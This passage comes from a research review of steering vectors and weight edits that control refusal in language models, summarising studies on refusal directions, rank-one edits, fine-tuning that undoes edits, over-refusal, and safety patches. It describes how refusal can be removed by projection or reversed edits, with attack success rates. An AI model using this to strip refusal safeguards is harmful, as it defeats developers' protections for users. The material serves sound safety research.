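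The algebra holds for any pair of fine-tuned copies, because s is the average of their two task vectors and b is half the difference. But b, like a steering vector, also includes the effect of anything else that differs between the two sets of replies.

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, measured how large the shared part is in real models. They trained one copy of a model to prefer more helpful replies and another to prefer less helpful ones, and did the same for harmlessness. Across three models, the cosine between the two task vectors in each pair ranged from −0.47 to −0.71. It would have been −1 if the copies had moved in exactly opposite directions. If the two task vectors are equally long, the shared part s is between about 0.4 and 0.6 times as long as b.

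Removing the shared part seemed to help. In the smallest model, using both contrasts raised the harmlessness score from −2.27 to 3.59, while adding only the two positive task vectors raised it to 1.97. Helpfulness was almost the same either way. But some of the gain may come from making a larger change to the weights, because both versions used a coefficient of 1 and, by the same geometry, the contrast is about 1.8 times as long as a single task vector.

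Subtracting the task vectors of opposite copies can also remove too much. When Liang and colleagues repeated the training with a reinforcement learning method and three different random seeds, each copy's task vector was similar from run to run, with cosines of 0.87 to 0.93, but the differences between opposite copies had cosines of only 0.21 to 0.26. The stable part was apparently what the opposite copies shared, so subtracting it left mostly noise. The vectors from this training also made one model refuse about 70% of a set of harmless factual questions. The figure was 10% with the original method, which learned directly from pairs of replies and gave nearly identical vectors every time.

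Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, applied the contrast to refusal, following a construction from Fierro and Roger (2025). They trained one copy of a model towards refusing and one towards complying, then added the difference between the copies' weights to the original model to make it refuse more. They also tried confining the change to the roughly 5% of weights that seemed to matter most for refusal. One Llama model originally refused 42.2% of harmful requests about crime and 1.2% of harmless ones. The unconfined change raised these to 86.0% and 15.4%, while the confined change raised them to 83.6% and only 2.6%. But for sexual content in the same model, confining the change left refusal of harmful requests about the same and raised refusal of harmless ones from 3.8% to 7.2%.

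### Writing an activation edit into the weights

Some changes to activations are changes to weights in disguise. A layer adds to the residual stream by multiplying a list of numbers z by a weight matrix W, giving Wz. Projection then deletes the part of Wz that lies along a direction r of length one:

Wz − r(r·Wz) = (W − r rᵀW)z

Here rᵀW is a single row of numbers. The bracket on the right doesn't depend on z, so a researcher can compute it once and save it in place of W. For example, let r = (1, 0) be the formality direction, and let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). For z = (1, 1), the layer writes (3, 3), and projection leaves (0, 3). The new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 3), so it writes (0, 3) without a separate projection step.

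The matrix that this subtracts, r rᵀW, is a rank-one edit, meaning it has the form u wᵀ, the product of two vectors. For an input z, such an edit adds u multiplied by the number w·z to the output, so it can change the output only along u. If the matrix being edited has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while the two vectors hold 8,192 in total. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune with less compute and memory, learns a sum of a few such products. In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, the LoRA adapters amounted to 0.124% of the model's weights.

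Changing the minus sign to a plus makes the edit amplify whatever already lies along r. A 2025 method called rank-one safety injection strengthens refusal this way, according to *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*

Activation addition can't be built into a weight matrix in this way. It adds the same vector whatever the input, and a matrix can't do that because multiplying it by an input of zeros always gives zeros. Some layers also add a constant vector, called a bias, after multiplying. The steering vector could be included there, but many recent language models don't use biases.

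### Where the equivalence ends

For small changes, the link between activations and weights goes further than projection. Suppose a layer multiplies an activation h by W. Changing both slightly gives

(W + ΔW)(h + Δh) = Wh + WΔh + ΔWh + ΔWΔh

If both changes are small, the last term is negligible, and a shift in activations has the same effect as a change in weights whenever WΔh = ΔWh. Because ΔWh depends on h, the shift has to vary with the prompt to match the weight change on every prompt. A fixed steering vector can at best match it on average.

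Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out this first-order equivalence for the layers of current language models and tested it on four models. They trained small adapters that compute a shift from the current activation. The adapters had at most 0.04% as many trainable parameters as the model, but their average accuracy on six tests, mostly of reasoning and arithmetic, came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning. A version that learned only fixed vectors trailed full fine-tuning by 1.7 to 4.7 points on average.

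Where the shift is applied also affects which weight changes it can imitate. A shift to the input of one of these layers can imitate changes to the layer's earlier matrices but not to its last one. A shift applied after the layer has added its result to the residual stream can imitate both.

Editing weights and steering still differ in what they can do. A layer adds something computed from its input, F(x), to the input x itself, so its output is x + F(x). Editing the layer's output weights changes only F(x), while steering afterwards acts on the sum. Suppose F(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Inputs of 2 and −2 then give outputs of 4 and −2. Doubling F by editing the weights changes these outputs to 6 and −2. Neither scaling the original outputs nor adding a fixed amount to them reproduces both results. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 6 and −3, and adding 2 gives 6 and 0.

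When Adila and colleagues trained weights and steering together, the two mostly learned the same change, as the first-order account predicts. Forcing them to learn different changes sometimes gave better results than either alone. Adila and colleagues warn that the equivalence may not hold for large changes, and steering a safety behaviour can require a large change. They didn't test refusal or any other safety behaviour.

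### Undoing an edit and reversing it

Suppose a developer strengthens refusal by adding αΔ to a model's weights, and publishes Δ and α. Anyone with the edited model can subtract αΔ to recover the original weights, and with them the original behaviour, apart from rounding error. Even if the developer doesn't publish Δ, anyone can compute αΔ if the weights from before and after the edit are both released, by subtracting one set from the other.

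Subtracting αΔ from the original model is just as easy, but the resulting model may never have existed, and the arithmetic doesn't determine how it behaves. Sometimes it does behave in the opposite way. Liang and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness scores rose and fell smoothly with their coefficients, which they varied from −1 to 1. They recommend that any release of such vectors include usage guidelines and safety validation.

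The robot experiments gave a different result. For one skill that the unedited model performed almost every time, success fell to 0% when Wang and colleagues subtracted the task vector and to 50% when they added it at the same strength. The model already had the skill, and adding more of the same change seems to have overshot. Success fell in both directions, as it does when the squared term in the response to steering outweighs the linear one.

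Projection is harder to undo than addition if only the direction is public. In the formality example, projection changed the first row of W from (2, 1) to (0, 0), and the old row can't be recovered from the new matrix and r = (1, 0) alone. Restoring it requires the original weights or the full difference r rᵀW. This is a small obstacle for most open-weight models, because the original weights are available to download.

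### What further training does to an edit

People who download open-weight models often fine-tune them, so an edit to the weights has to survive training that its maker doesn't control. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, from August 2026, tested whether two edits survive such training in five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. One edit suppressed refusal, and the other was the brevity edit described earlier. Each edited model then went through further training, once by supervised fine-tuning on general instructions and once by reinforcement learning. Neither dataset was designed to reverse the edits, but about 0.1% of the instruction data consisted of refusals.

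The first edit cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning brought it back to 61%, while reinforcement learning left it at 7%. The two kinds of training used different data, so the gap doesn't show that one method preserves edits better than the other. Results also varied widely between models. After supervised fine-tuning, one model returned to its original refusal rate, while another kept 56% of the edit's effect. The brevity edit held up better, though little in the training data rewarded long answers. It had cut the average summary by more than 40%, to 60.7 tokens, and the average was 68.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 59.4 after reinforcement learning.

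Refusal returned even though further training restored very little of what the edit had deleted, at most 0.79% across all 20 runs. The training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random directions, but the pattern of these changes was almost unrelated to the one the edit had removed. The amount of refusal that returned did not correlate significantly with how much of the edit was reversed. The models seem to have learned another way to refuse, which the experiment didn't identify.

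A developer therefore can't tell whether an edit still works by inspecting the weights. A safety edit could be almost intact and have lost its effect, so someone has to test the model's behaviour again after each round of training. The researchers also expect that repeating the original edit on a model that has recovered would do little, because refusal no longer depends on that direction, but they didn't try it.

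Skills can return even faster than refusal did. Wang and colleagues subtracted a robot skill from a model, then retrained the model on that skill for 250 steps. Its success rate rose from 0% to 85%, while a model that had never learned the skill was still at 0% after the same training. The subtraction had apparently hidden the skill without erasing it, though the test covered only one skill and one training run.

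Both studies removed something the model had already learned, and in both the model could recover it quickly. Neither tested an edit that strengthens refusal. The brevity result suggests that such an edit might last through training that doesn't oppose it, but someone who wants a model to comply can choose training data that opposes the edit.

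## Is removing a behaviour really the mirror image of adding it?

Reversing the sign of a steering vector is easy, but it doesn't guarantee that the behaviour reverses too. Researchers have to test whether it does, and many of the relevant experiments concern refusal.

### One direction in 13 models

The best-known result comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, June 2024), which studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. Each model had a refusal direction in activation space, along which its tendency to refuse varied. Deleting this direction sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model refused to list three health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially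 harmful".

The deletion did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic moved by at most 1.5 points, while scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1 to 3.5 points. But some refusal survived when the Llama 2 models ran with their standard instruction to avoid harmful content, and the attack success rate was only 4% to 23%. Arditi and colleagues suspected that they had disabled the model's trained tendency to refuse but not its ability to follow an instruction to refuse.

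"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" shows that the same direction can be used to remove refusal by projection and induce it by addition. Because these are different operations, the result doesn't show that reversing the sign of a single operation reverses the behaviour, which makes it weaker evidence for a mirror image than it first appears. The researchers also picked each model's direction from many candidates, looking for one that worked both ways. Every model tested had such a direction, but a typical contrast set may not produce it.

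Cheng and colleagues tested both adding and subtracting a refusal vector in three newer models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Without steering, the models answered at least 99% of harmless requests, and adding the vector cut this to 3% or less. Subtracting it raised the attack success rate on harmful requests from at most 4% to between 80% and 85%. The reversal is clear, although Cheng and colleagues had selected vectors that worked in both directions. Removal was somewhat less complete than addition, and the scoring may explain part of that gap. A reply to a harmless request counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as an apology, but a reply to a harmful request counted as a success only if a judge model found unsafe content in it. A vague reply with no apology and nothing dangerous would count as a failure in either test, and harmful requests probably attract more of these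 replies.

### What a steerability score of 0.99 means

Bodin and colleagues published a more thorough test in October 2026. They looked for a place in the model where steering could both remove and induce refusal, but they reported results for all seven of their refusal vectors, including those that worked poorly. They tried to remove refusal on two benchmarks of harmful requests and to induce it on three benchmarks of harmless ones, with 100 prompts in each. Two of the harmless benchmarks use requests worded like harmful ones, and the third uses ordinary requests.

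For every prompt, they ran the model at a range of steering strengths. A vector succeeded on that prompt if at least one strength produced the target response in readable text. Steerability is then

S = ½(R + C)

where R is the share of harmless prompts that the vector could turn from an answer to a refusal, and C is the share of harmful prompts that it could turn from a refusal to an answer, each averaged over its benchmarks. Both shares leave out prompts on which the unsteered model already gave the target response, so the ceiling effect doesn't distort the comparison.

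| Model and vector | Refusal induced (R) | Refusal removed (C) | Steerability (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B, best of seven | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Tülu-3-8B, worst of seven | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Tülu-3-8B, random direction | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, best of seven | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, worst of seven | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random direction | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

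*Results from Bodin and colleagues.*

A vector can score 0.99 only if it works almost perfectly in both directions. Lower scores are harder to interpret, because a vector that always induced refusal and never removed it would still score 0.5. The worst vector on Tülu-3-8B, which scored 0.73, induced refusal on every harmless prompt but removed it on fewer than half of the harmful ones. All seven vectors on that model induced refusal on at least 99% of harmless prompts, so the choice of contrast set mattered mainly for removal, which accounts for nearly all of the spread in scores from 0.73 to 0.99. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the choice mattered in both directions, though still more for removal.

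Searching over strengths overstates how well every vector works, because it amounts to choosing the best strength for each prompt after seeing the results. On one of the harmful benchmarks, no single strength of the best Tülu vector came close to 99% compliance. At a medium strength, the model complied with 80% of requests, and almost all the text was still readable. At the next strength in the published results, compliance rose to 88%, but 18% of the responses broke down into repetition. At the highest strength, every response broke down.

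Searching over several strengths can raise the success rate even when the direction is random. On the same benchmark, Tülu-3-8B complied with 3% of requests without steering, and with no more than 5% at any one of those strengths when steered along the random direction. When Bodin and colleagues counted a success at any strength, the random direction removed refusal on 12% of the harmful prompts across the two benchmarks. A score of 0.18 is therefore roughly what a random vector would get on this model.

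How much this matters depends on who is steering. A developer serving many users needs a strength that works for all of them, so the results at a fixed strength apply. Someone running an open-weight model privately can try again after a failure, so the searched score describes their situation better.

The experiment also tested whether a model's own fine-tuning data gives the best contrast sets, as Bodin and colleagues expected. On Tülu-3-8B, vectors from its own data scored 0.066 higher on average than the others. But vectors from the same data had a larger advantage, 0.090, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which as far as anyone knows never trained on it. The data seems to make better contrast sets for some reason other than the model having trained on it.

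One likely reason is how well the refusals and the compliant replies match. Bodin and colleagues also selected examples by how familiar they seemed to the model. One selection for the Llama model drew its refusals and its compliant replies from the collections in very different proportions, so subtracting one set from the other also picked up differences between the collections. The resulting vector scored 0.489, against an average of 0.943 for random selections of the same size.

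### The distance to the boundary

Bodin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a mirror image. They assume that a flat boundary separates the activations that lead to refusal from those that lead to compliance, and that the activations are spread evenly around an axis perpendicular to this boundary. Under these assumptions, they prove that the difference of means is also perpendicular to the boundary, so it gives the shortest route across in either direction.

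In the formality example, the boundary is the vertical line where the first coordinate equals 2. The formal average (3, 1) and the informal average (1, 1) are each one unit from it, so a push straight across reaches the boundary after one unit from either side. If the vector is tilted by an angle θ from that direction, the required push from either side grows to 1/cos θ units, which is two units for a tilt of 60 degrees.

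Some evidence fits this picture. On Tülu-3-8B, the typical harmful request and the typical ordinary harmless request needed pushes of about the same size in opposite directions. Harmless requests worded like harmful ones needed pushes only 20% to 60% as large, which is consistent with their already being near the boundary.

Tilt alone doesn't explain the worst vector's results. A tilted vector should have worked poorly in both directions, but this one induced refusal on every harmless prompt. When it failed to remove refusal, the text almost always broke down before the model complied. One possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that a crude push is enough to produce a refusal because the same stock reply suits any request. A compliant answer has to fit the particular request, which might require the rest of the model to keep working. The judge also used a broad definition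 of refusal that included deflecting or moralising.

### Neither direction is always easier

An earlier experiment found the opposite imbalance. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested refusal with multiple-choice questions. Subtracting the vector had a larger effect than adding it in all three sizes of Llama 2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Steering was also less effective in the larger models. The ceiling effect could explain this imbalance if the models already favoured the refusing answers. Choosing an answer also doesn't require writing a coherent reply, which is where Bodin and colleagues' weaker vectors failed.

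Adding a personality trait seems to damage a model's text more easily than removing one. *Steering at the Source* (2026) amplified and suppressed traits in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Strong steering damaged the text either way, but amplification damaged it sooner and more steeply. The paper's explanation is that suppressing a trait moves the model towards neutral replies, while amplifying it moves the model towards extreme behaviour unlike anything it normally produces.

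*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of public figures, and found that increasing the steering coefficient strengthened the behaviour up to a point, then weakened it. A researcher who compares one positive coefficient with one negative coefficient could therefore conclude that one direction has a weaker effect when its coefficient is only past the peak. The shape of the curve also varied with the type of behaviour, so results from refusal may not apply to other behaviours.

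### Several ways to refuse

A model can decline a request because it is harmful, incomplete, or impossible for a language model to carry out. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In the model they compared in detail, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost at right angles.

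When they added these directions, the differences almost disappeared. On the test set, the unsteered models refused exactly half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. In 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, the steered model refused at least 85% of both. Steering made the models refuse more without making them any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the replies. A direction from questions that treat the model as a person produced replies stressing that it isn't human, while one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

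By contrast, deleting one of the directions typically reversed only 1%, 7% or 20% of refusals of harmful requests, depending on the model. Deleting a direction computed from all 11 kinds together reversed 70% to 87%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds share a common core, but that each also has parts of its own.

Their results for the main safety direction are hard to reconcile. They report that deleting it made safety refusals collapse, while 30% to 50% of refusals of incomplete or impossible requests survived. But on the pooled test of harmful requests, deleting the same direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals. The difference may come from which requests were in each test. Until someone resolves it, the paper is good evidence that adding and deleting differ, but weaker evidence of how much refusal one direction controls.

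A model with two ways of producing the same behaviour would show this pattern. Suppose a model writes formally whenever either of its two coordinates is above 2. An informal activation at (1, 1) becomes formal if we add either (2, 0), which takes it to (3, 1), or (0, 2), which takes it to (1, 3). But a formal activation at (3, 3) stays formal when we subtract (2, 0), because the result, (1, 3), still has one coordinate above 2. It also stays formal when we project out the first coordinate, which gives (0, 3). Adding a vector can therefore produce a behaviour even when subtracting the same vector doesn't remove it.

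Wang and colleagues found a similar split when they counted how many directions are needed to control a behaviour. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress it, where using fewer works less well and using more adds little. By that definition, refusals that come from safety training have a dimensionality of one. A single direction is enough, though several different ones worked about equally well.

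Refusals that came from an instruction to refuse everything were hard to control in both models. In the Llama model, adding more than about three directions brought little further improvement, and deleting up to five failed to suppress the refusals. In the Qwen model, deletion changed the refusals but made the text much less coherent. Directions taken from safety refusals did little to suppress the instructed refusals, which fits Arditi and colleagues' suspicion about Llama 2. However, Wang and colleagues tuned the strength and location of addition on separate prompts but used a fixed default for deletion, so part of the gap between addition and deletion may reflect the tuning.

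### Vectors that push the wrong way

Average results can also hide prompts on which steering works backwards. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) checked for this on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about personas. For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the behaviour over the one that didn't, at several positive and negative coefficients, and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the line's slope steerability, which is different from the success rate that Bodin and colleagues call by the same name.

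Every behaviour had some questions with a negative slope, and in several sets almost half of the questions did. The slopes for preferring immediate rewards, one of the behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues had steered, fell into two clusters on either side of the average. Corrigibility was more consistent, and most of its questions had slopes close to a high average.

Sign symmetry still holds when the slope is negative, because adding and subtracting the vector have opposite effects, but the vector has the wrong label for that prompt. Sign symmetry fails when adding and subtracting the vector both change the behaviour in the same direction. A straight-line fit can't detect this, because a behaviour that rises equally in both cases gives a slope of zero, as does a vector with no effect.

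A vector's label can be wrong because the vector has picked up something besides the behaviour. A formality vector, for example, may also carry length. If the most formal answer to a question is a curt "No, thank you", adding that vector could make the reply longer and chattier. Tan and colleagues found a similar problem in their own vectors. Steering worked better for some behaviours when the target answer was labelled A, and for others when it was labelled B, even though they had balanced the labels in the contrast sets. Such biases explained much of the variation between questions in some sets and little of it in others.

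In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of writing the prompts in a contrast set. All seven moved the behaviour in the intended direction on average, but often moved individual samples the other way. Steering worked better when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations were well separated. However, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* found that separation did not predict success across its 50 behaviours. Researchers therefore don't yet have a dependable way to tell how well a vector will work without testing it.

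A contrastive vector sometimes points the opposite way from its label for a whole task. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) studied how sharply a model's response curves along different directions in activation space, and used the part of each contrastive vector that lies along the flattest directions to check the vector's sign. The sign was wrong on three of the four tasks. A label such as "towards formality" therefore doesn't guarantee that a positive coefficient will make the output more formal.

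### When the model reasons first

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model reads this reasoning as it composes its answer, so the reasoning can be a second source of refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested how this affects steering in one reasoning model with 8 billion weights, using 100 harmful requests, all of which the model refused without steering.

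| Steering | Reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Away from refusal | None | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| None | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

*Results from Yang and colleagues, using the same steering vector throughout.*

Under steering, the model still refused most of the requests when its original reasoning was kept, but it answered nearly all of them when it wrote new reasoning. With the steering switched off and the new reasoning kept, it still answered about half. The reasoning can evidently carry a decision to refuse or comply from one step to the next.

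The 70% figure is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues take it as a sign that the original reasoning was working against the steering, but their comparison doesn't include the model with neither reasoning nor steering, which might refuse less to begin with. They also tested only the removal of refusal, so the experiment can't show whether adding it is the mirror image. If reasoning tends to preserve whatever decision it already contains, then reasoning that leads to a helpful answer should resist steering towards refusal in the same way, and the mirror image would hold.

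### How the push travels through the model

In their April 2026 case study, Cheng and colleagues traced what happens to a refusal vector after someone adds it. Much of its effect passes through the attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head computes scores, which set how much information each token takes from each earlier one, and values, which are the information itself. A steering vector could change either the scores or the values.

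The experiment separated the effects of attention scores and values by running each model with and without steering, then putting the unsteered scores or values back into the steered run. Restoring the scores reduced steering success by an average of 8.8 percentage points across three models and both directions, while restoring the values reduced it by 64 points. Restoring the scores reduced success at inducing refusal by 3 to 11 points and at removing it by 6 to 15, compared with 47 to 96 and 50 to 74 points for the values. The vector therefore seems to leave the model attending to much the same parts of the text, but to change the information it takes from them.

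Suppose an attention head takes 50%, 30% and 20% of its input from three tokens, and steering has added 2 to the formality coordinate of each. The weighted average rises by 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2. It would rise by 2 whatever the percentages were, because they always add up to 100%. The head then multiplies the average by a fixed matrix, so the steering vector's direct contribution through this head is a fixed vector multiplied by the coefficient. Changing the coefficient's sign reverses the direction of that contribution.

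This argument leaves out the rescaling before each attention step. Rescaling can't change the contribution's sign, but it can change its size by different amounts in the two directions. In the formality example, adding (2, 0) to (2, 1) gives (4, 1), and subtracting it gives (0, 1). The first result is about four times as long as the second, so rescaling both to the same length leaves the positive push about a quarter the size of the negative one. In a real model, the steering vector is usually a smaller part of a much longer activation, so the imbalance should be smaller.

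Cheng and colleagues interpreted the fixed contributions by looking up which words they matched most closely. Several heads matched words such as "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never", even when the steering vector matched nothing intelligible. At least one important head worked against the steering, and its words made sense only after the researchers reversed its sign.

They also looked for the smallest set of connections that could carry the effect, and found that about a tenth of those after the steering point were enough to recover 85% of it. In two of the models, they compared vectors from three training methods. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but they used sets of connections that overlapped by roughly 90% or more. Connections identified from only harmful or only harmless prompts also largely sufficed. Adding and removing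 refusal therefore seem to rely on many of the same connections, which is a better reason to expect them to mirror each other than the vector's change of sign alone.

The vector also acts through the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately and doesn't respond in proportion to its input. Blocking the vector's direct effect on these parts reduced steering success by 45 points on average, but which direction was affected more depended on the model. In the Llama model, success fell by 76 points for removing refusal and 50 for inducing it. In the Qwen model, it fell by 33 points for removing refusal and 60 for inducing it. Cheng and colleagues didn't examine the feed-forward parts closely, and they studied only refusal.

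### What is algebra and what is experiment

Adding a steering vector and subtracting it produce equal and opposite changes in the steered activations or weights. If the model responds smoothly, small pushes in the two directions also change behaviour in opposite ways, unless the slope along the vector is zero. None of this depends on how the model represents refusal, so it will hold for future models as well.

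But turning a refusal into an answer takes a large push, and at that size the algebra doesn't guarantee that a single direction will control the behaviour, that the vector has the right sign for a given prompt, or that the text will stay readable when the model is pushed either way. Researchers have repeatedly found vectors that can either strengthen or weaken the refusals that come from safety training, in open-weight chat models that mostly have fewer than 10 billion weights. The pattern is consistent enough that a published method for strengthening refusal can probably also be used to weaken it, though not necessarily as easily.

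## What happens to safety when steering is used with good intentions?

People often steer models for good reasons, such as making them refuse harmful requests more reliably or changing an unrelated trait like agreeableness. Steering towards refusal generally works, though it usually makes the model refuse more harmless requests too. Steering towards another trait can unintentionally weaken refusal, and a quick check with plainly harmful requests often misses the damage.

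### Writing more refusal into the weights

A small edit to the weights can strengthen refusal permanently. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, called theirs rank-one safety injection. They computed a refusal direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, using the usual difference of means, and then changed every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

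W′ = W + α s w̄ᵀ

Here s is the refusal direction, scaled to length one, and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* describes this method as projection with a plus sign, which is close but not exact. For an input z, the edit adds α(w̄·z)s, where w̄·z is the average of the numbers the layer writes. In the earlier formality example, W had the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). For an input of (1, 0), the layer writes (2, 0), which averages 1, so with α = 1 the edit adds (1, 0). Projection with a plus sign would add (2, 0). If a layer's numbers averaged below zero, the edit would push away from s. The formula doesn't prevent this, so the support for the method has to come from experiments.

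Abu Shairah and colleagues tested nine chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on 550 harmful instructions. The average refusal rate rose from 93.5% to 98.9%. Six of the models already refused more than 95% of the instructions, so most of the gain came from the other three. Yi-6B-Chat rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, a small Llama model from 79.5% to 92.7%, and the smallest Qwen model from 90.4% to 99.3%. On the hardest collection of jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate fell from 90.7% to 36.7% for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and from 89.4% to 44.6% for Yi-6B-Chat.

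On average, the nine models answered 97.8% of 512 harmless instructions, down slightly from 99.4%. Yi-6B-Chat dropped from 99.6% to 97.7%, and the smallest Qwen model had the largest drop, from 98.6% to 91.4%. These were ordinary instructions, not ones worded like harmful requests, so the test probably understates the drop.

Abu Shairah and colleagues also edited four models whose makers had deliberately fine-tuned them to ignore safety. Because these models refused less often, a contrast set run on them captured little refusal, so the researchers temporarily instructed each model to reject harmful requests while they computed the direction. Refusal rates, measured without the instruction, rose from 24–66% before the edit to 46–100% after it. When the direction was computed without the instruction, the edit lowered refusal rates in three of the four models, in one case from 50% to 34%. An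 edit meant to strengthen refusal can therefore weaken it if the contrast set contains too little refusal.

The model that refused 100% of the harmful instructions in the main test was still vulnerable to 82% of the prompts in one jailbreak collection. A perfect score on plain requests can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model resists jailbreaks.

### One patch for many fine-tuned models

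Many organisations use open-weight models that someone else has fine-tuned, often without knowing how the fine-tuning affected refusal. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tried to repair such models without retraining them. They computed a direction once, from the developer's official chat model, and packaged it as a small, removable set of weight changes that can be attached to any fine-tuned version of the same model. The edit uses the same projection as refusal removal but adds it instead of subtracting it. Their main results come from a version with a separate direction for each layer.

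The models were scored from 0 to 100 on 15 benchmarks in four areas. Higher scores are better in every area, so a drop in the over-refusal score means a model refused more harmless requests.

| Group | Safety | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights (8 models) | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion (4 models) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
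| Llama, 8 billion (4 models) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen, 27 billion (4 models) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

*Average change in score after adding the patch, from Han and Takahashi.*

In the small Llama group, the average safety score rose from 50.9 to 59.3, which is higher than the official model's 55.8. But only two of the eight models started more than six points below the official model, and one of those was the pre-trained model, which had not been through the official chat training. Another of the eight was a version from which someone had deliberately removed refusal, yet it scored only 1.9 points below the official model, so either the removal or the scoring must have worked poorly.

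The scoring is open to doubt. Three language models judged each reply and the majority decided, but all three agreed on only 22% of about 276,000 replies. Using a single judge could turn the measured safety gain into a loss. Han and Takahashi therefore treat the sizes of the changes as rough.

Over-refusal increased more in the larger models. In the 27-billion-parameter Qwen group, the judges found that the models refused about 59% of harmless test requests before the patch and 67% after it. Size may not explain the difference, because the patch was twice as strong on the larger models as on the small ones.

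The contrast set seems to matter at least as much. A cruder patch that used one direction for the whole network raised the small Qwen group's cyber-misuse score by 26.8 points, but left the models refusing about 95% of the harmless test requests. The harmless half of the contrast set included exam questions and requests worded like harmful ones. Subtracting their average pushes a model away from how it normally handles such prompts. Han and Takahashi replaced these prompts with ordinary instructions and retested the per-layer patch on two models whose over-refusal it had worsened. The change in the over-refusal score went from −4.8 to +1.2 in one model and from −4.2 to +4.5 in the other, although the second model's safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6.

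They also compared the patch with two older methods on the eight small Llama models. SafetyLock, which steers activations, gained 5.8 points on safety but lost 13.8 on over-refusal. RESTA, which adds a task vector for safety, gained 5.9 points on safety and 1.6 on over-refusal. RESTA's average over the four areas equalled the patch's, so the choice between them depends on how much over-refusal an organisation will accept.

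### Leaving harmless requests alone

A fixed refusal vector pushes the model towards refusing every prompt, harmful or not. One remedy is to steer only when a separate classifier flags the prompt as unsafe. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that this avoided much of the damage to harmless requests and kept much of the safety gain. Steering was not applied to harmful requests that the classifier missed.

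Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, do without a classifier by making the push depend on the activation itself:

h′ = h + αΔh

Here Δ is a matrix computed in advance. It should turn the activation from a harmful request into roughly the refusal vector, and the activation from a harmless request into roughly zero.

Suppose someone wants a model to write formally in emails but not in chats. Chats always produce activations of the form (x, 0), emails average (1, 2), and the formality vector is (2, 0). Multiplying an activation by the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) gives the push to apply. The average email gets (2, 0), the full formality vector, and every chat gets (0, 0). An email at (2, 1) gets only (1, 0), half the usual push, because its second coordinate is closer to the 0 found in chats. Chats get no push because the matrix uses only the second coordinate, which is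 always zero for them. This means that the matrix's rows lie in the null space of the chat activations.

In a real model, harmless activations vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so an exact null space would contain few usable directions. Sheng and colleagues instead treat the directions in which harmless activations are weakest as the null space. They then use linear regression to fit a matrix that uses only those directions and maps harmful activations as closely as possible to the refusal vector. Steering therefore still changes the activations for harmless requests, but only slightly.

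| Model and steering | Jailbreak prompts refused | Harmless look-alikes answered | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 48% | 92% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed refusal vector | 100% | 4% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer | 92% | 91% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 21% | 97% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed refusal vector | 100% | 72% | 1% |
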